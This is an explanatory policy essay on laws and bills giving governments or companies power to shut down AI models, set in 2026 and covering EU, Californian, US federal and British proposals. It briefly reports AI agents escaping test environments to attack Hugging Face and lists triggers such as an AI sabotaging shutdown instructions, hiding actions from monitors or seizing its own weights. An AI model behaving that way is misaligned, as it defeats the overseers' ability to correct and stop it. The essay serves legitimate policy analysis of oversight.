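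One successful drill is weak evidence that a withdrawal will work. Even ten successes in ten independent drills are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in four. Lowering that bound to one in twenty takes 59 successes in a row. A developer can run that many drills only by automating the technical part and running it every week or so, with a full drill involving staff and customers a few times a year. It should also repeat the drill after adding a cloud platform or changing how it issues tokens.

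Real withdrawals provide better evidence than drills because the load, customers and pressure are real. For Fable 5, the public record shows who gave the order and when, but not how quickly each endpoint stopped, whether any tokens kept working, or how many customers switched successfully. An assessor examining Anthropic should ask for the logs from the evening of 12 June.

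## Who may order a shutdown

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to, although Anthropic thought the model was safe enough to keep in service. Anyone who can command the holder of a control point can use it. A developer's board can order or forbid a shutdown, a judge can issue an injunction, and a government can use whatever powers it has. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can act without anyone's permission. More effective shutdown controls give all of these people more power, so it matters who may lawfully order a shutdown and on what grounds.

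### The laws and bills in early December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only main text that is already law. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Providers must build these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

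In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, after AI agents had broken out of test environments, he asked state agencies to reconsider some of the same measures, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His order of 18 September 2026 gave the agencies until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch was feasible, but did not require one (The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). When he signed it, Newsom acknowledged that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The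 Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and state officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Five days later, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if the matter is still open (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January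 Action*, 2026).

Two bills in Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but they differ on who decides when to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security order large AI companies to stop their systems. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), though Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the company. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance his bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so the result doesn't show how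 the full Senate would vote.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or the AI systems in them, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026). The government has rejected the idea.

| Text | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order it | How fast | Copies outside the developer's hands |
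|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider builds in a stop for the person overseeing the system | That person; national authorities can also require withdrawal or recall | Authorities may allow at most 15 working days | Covered wherever the system is in use in the EU |
| EU, general-purpose models | No switch specified | The Commission | No fixed time | The Commission can ask for a recall, but the provider can't recover published weights |
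| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers, the models they control; large computing clusters, their customers' jobs | The developer, under its own safety plan | "Promptly" | Only those on such a cluster |
| California's proposals | Large developers, their models | State officials, if the developer fails to act | Immediately | An order to the developer wouldn't reach them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial operators, the models they host | The secretary of homeland security | As soon as practicable | Only those that such an operator hosts |
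| British amendment | UK data centres, themselves and the AI systems in them | The Secretary of State | No fixed time | Those in a UK data centre, if many people or an essential service use them |

The last column depends mostly on whom the law addresses. Sobel's amendment and one clause of SB 1047 put duties on whoever runs the machines, so they could reach a copy that its developer lost years ago, which a law addressed to the developer can't do. None of the shutdown orders would do much about a copy on a private server in another country.

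California's drafters still have to settle whom the state could order to shut down a system. Saxena describes the shutdown power as covering cases where the developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. Ordering the developer to act makes sense if it won't, but if it can't, the state has to be able to order someone else, such as the cloud company.

None of the texts sets a maximum time for completing a shutdown. The EU's limit of 15 working days is meant for withdrawing a risky product from the market, and "promptly" and "as soon as practicable" are open to interpretation. The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write detailed rules, which could set a maximum time between the order and the last answer from any endpoint.

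### Which incidents would count

Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary could intervene if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary could also intervene if an AI system's unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. California's existing safety law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so the federal bill would allow intervention at a much lower level of harm.

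Yet the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside "structured testing" and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the attack stopped being part of the test when the agents entered another company's servers, but a company facing an emergency order would argue that it was still part of the test.

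An exemption for tests is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would stop if every result could bring a federal order. The exemption should end as soon as an agent affects a system outside the test. California is moving towards this limit. Newsom's September order asked for a definition of reportable incidents that includes loss of control, with the Hugging Face attack as its example (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

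The bill's revenue test creates another gap, because it covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when the government ordered its withdrawal, so it had earned nothing the year before. Unless the department counts a whole family of models as one system, a new model could be exempt in the months when its abilities are least understood and no open model can match them.

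Sobel's amendment has a similar problem. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and backs the amendment, said it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the power applies only when an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre has contributed to a compromise of important networks, and the amendment defines "used or deployed" as available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A model still in a laboratory would not meet that definition, so ministers apparently could not use the power against the secret project Miotti has in mind.

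### What compulsion would add

Supporters of a mandated switch are asking for both a duty on the company to be able to stop a model and a power to make the company stop it.

The bill would require AI companies to maintain a way of shutting down their own systems. Lieu says they currently have no legal obligation to do so, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The duty matters because a company that has never rehearsed a withdrawal may find in an emergency that some endpoints still respond. The bill would also require milder controls that a careful developer wants anyway, such as blocking accounts, reducing computing power, disabling one capability and moving dependent services to an earlier version.

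But a duty that exists only on paper could make things worse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. The warning is fair when a regulator only checks documents. It is less of a worry if someone independent regularly tests the switch, as Newsom's order proposed, because a company would fail a drill that left three endpoints running even if its documents were in order.

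The testers also have to be independent in practice. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. Newsom's experts suggest that state officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. Assigning auditors this way would remove much of the pressure, but the state would have to find enough auditors who understand these systems and don't hope to work for the companies later.

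The power to order a shutdown addresses a different weakness, which is that developers lose money when they stop a profitable model. Kennedy's bill, the Kill Switch Act, would leave in place this incentive to keep the model running. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company earning $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day, so the fine would cost it about 15% of its revenue, and it might prefer to pay while its lawyers challenged the order. A fine set as a share of revenue would work better.

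Even a well-designed order will usually come too late to stop a fast incident. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to deal with a cyber intrusion as it happens, and the timing supports him, since companies would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it could have reported the attack as late as 4 August, about two weeks after it had stopped the agents. Newsom's experts want to cut California's reporting time from 15 days to 48 hours, which would help, but the response in the first hours would still be up to the developer. A government order is for cases where a company knows about a danger and keeps the model running anyway.

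### The danger of the order itself

Many people who want AI companies to have an off switch don't want this or any other president to control it. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the US government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A president in a dispute with an AI company could use a shutdown power against that company.

Supporters can reply that the government already has such a power and uses it with fewer safeguards. In June it cut off access to two models worldwide with a letter that didn't specify the concern. A statute could require stated grounds, evidence and a proportionate response, and the Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider milder steps before a full shutdown. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but the bill would improve matters only if it also limited the older powers, which officials could otherwise use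 to bypass the new process.

The process also needs people who can block a shutdown. Under the bill, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order, and the president appoints all three. The British amendment provides more outside scrutiny. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If the minister then used force, for example by closing premises, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. This scrutiny would come after the shutdown, as is probably unavoidable in an emergency, but the prospect of paying compensation might make a minister more careful.

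A shutdown power would also attract attackers. Someone who could forge an order might take a model away from millions of people, including those using it to defend their networks. The Kill Switch Act reduces this danger by leaving the controls with the company, so an attacker who broke into the department's computers couldn't shut a model down directly. The company would still have to verify that an order was real. Requiring more than one official to sign each order would help, and need not delay a shutdown.

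Suppose each official's signing key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and each official has a 90% chance of answering a night call within ten minutes. If these chances are independent, the rules compare as follows.

| Who must sign | Chance that a thief can forge an order in a year | Chance of a valid order within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 1% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 97% |
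| All three | 0.0001% | 73% |

Requiring two of three authorized people to sign a shutdown order is safer and faster than relying on one person. The rule protects against thieves much better than against a misuse of power, because three officials who answer to the same president may all sign for the same bad reason. At least one of the three should come from outside the government, such as a judge on call.

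Paul objected in the Senate because he was concerned about disruption. He said AI will be used throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act would not require this, because it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. But the prescription software may use a covered model, and would stop working if that model were shut down. The bill's requirement to move dependent services to a backup is therefore one of its most important provisions, and regulators should test the backup as carefully as the shutdown mechanism.

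The hardest objection to answer is that most of these powers can't stop a copy of an open model running on someone's own machine. A narrow law is still worth having for the largest hosted services, which can run thousands of agents at once, and a law that also applied to data centres would cover some of these copies. But if the strictest rules apply only to hosted models, developers have a reason to publish weights instead, and legislators should watch for that.

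#### Which government?

Even within the United States, several officials could gain the power to order a shutdown. The Frontier Act, a rival federal bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If Congress passed both bills and California passed its own, a developer could receive orders from two federal departments and a state. The developer would then need agreement from all three to restart a model that any one of them could halt.

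Congress may prevent this by overriding state law. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, which California's plan relies on. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary on 19 November under which more protective state laws would survive, but no bill text has followed. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

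### Why Britain said no

Sobel's amendment had 11 co-sponsors from several parties. MPs debated it in a large group of amendments on 16 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again there. He argued that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

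The government replied on 11 September that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". It said that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. It preferred to study the risks through the AI Security Institute and strengthen cyber defences through the bill, and said any further measures would have to be proportionate.

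A British minister can't stop a model in Virginia, as the government says. But Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted a power over systems in Britain, and the London area is Europe's largest market for data centres. If a model in one of those data centres were attacking hospitals and the operator refused to act, it would matter little that other models were running abroad. In its statement, the government doesn't explain what a minister would do in that case.

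A better argument against the amendment is that using the power could cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A minister who closed a whole data centre would cut off every customer in it, perhaps including hospitals, while a large AI service might carry on from another country. The amendment partly addresses this by letting ministers stop a single AI system and by requiring data centres to install the equipment needed to do so and hold regular exercises. If the exercises showed that an operator could stop one system without disrupting other customers, ministers would rarely need to close the whole data centre.

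The government proposed powers of its own in an amendment of 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and consultation are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would cover AI companies anywhere in the world and give ministers broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. Ministers had said in September that Britain couldn't control foreign AI, but the clause would give them some authority over the companies that make it. Britain can't easily force a foreign company to cooperate, though a company that wants British customers probably will.

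### Depending on someone else's switch

A country that relies on foreign AI may be unable to stop a dangerous model or keep access to a useful one. Miotti was referring to the first problem when he said Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down threats on its own soil. The events of June drew attention to the second problem. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) argues that a British kill switch would not address that problem, and urges British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

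Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, raised the June withdrawal in Parliament four days later, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. She asked how the government would prevent foreign decisions from derailing its plans for digital services. She said that ministers who thought this unlikely should consider what had just happened to Fable 5.

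Onwurah's wider concern was cloud computing. Amazon and Microsoft have 70–80% of the British public cloud market, according to the competition regulator. The government doesn't track how much its departments depend on them, though Onwurah had been asking about this for seven years. Her committee had heard a proposal for a period of "over-correction", in which departments would have to put large or risky contracts out to tender again. She asked for a review of the risks of having so few suppliers, and the Liberal Democrats wanted a national strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

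Another MP, who chairs Parliament's joint committee on national security, said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have stopped much of their public transport. Before signing a contract, the buyer of a bus or an AI model should find out which company can switch it off remotely and which government that company answers to.

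Complete independence isn't realistic. One MP asked Victoria Collins, who was presenting the Liberal Democrat amendments, what Britain should do about its reliance on Taiwanese chips, and she replied only that the country needed a strategy and clear priorities. Some of the evidence for alarm comes from interested parties. Collins cited a survey in which 83% of British IT decision-makers worried about how world events might affect their control over data, but it was by Civo, which sells British cloud services.

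A British company that uses Claude to pay its invoices could keep GPT-6 as a fallback, but one order from Washington could cover both suppliers. To guard against such an order, the fallback must come from a supplier in another country or run on machines the company controls. The second option usually requires open weights, since most developers of closed models won't hand over a copy. If the company keeps the copy on a server in its own office, neither the American nor the British government can easily stop it. If it rents space in a British data centre, an American order wouldn't stop the copy, but a power like Sobel's could still let a British minister shut it down if an essential service depended on it.
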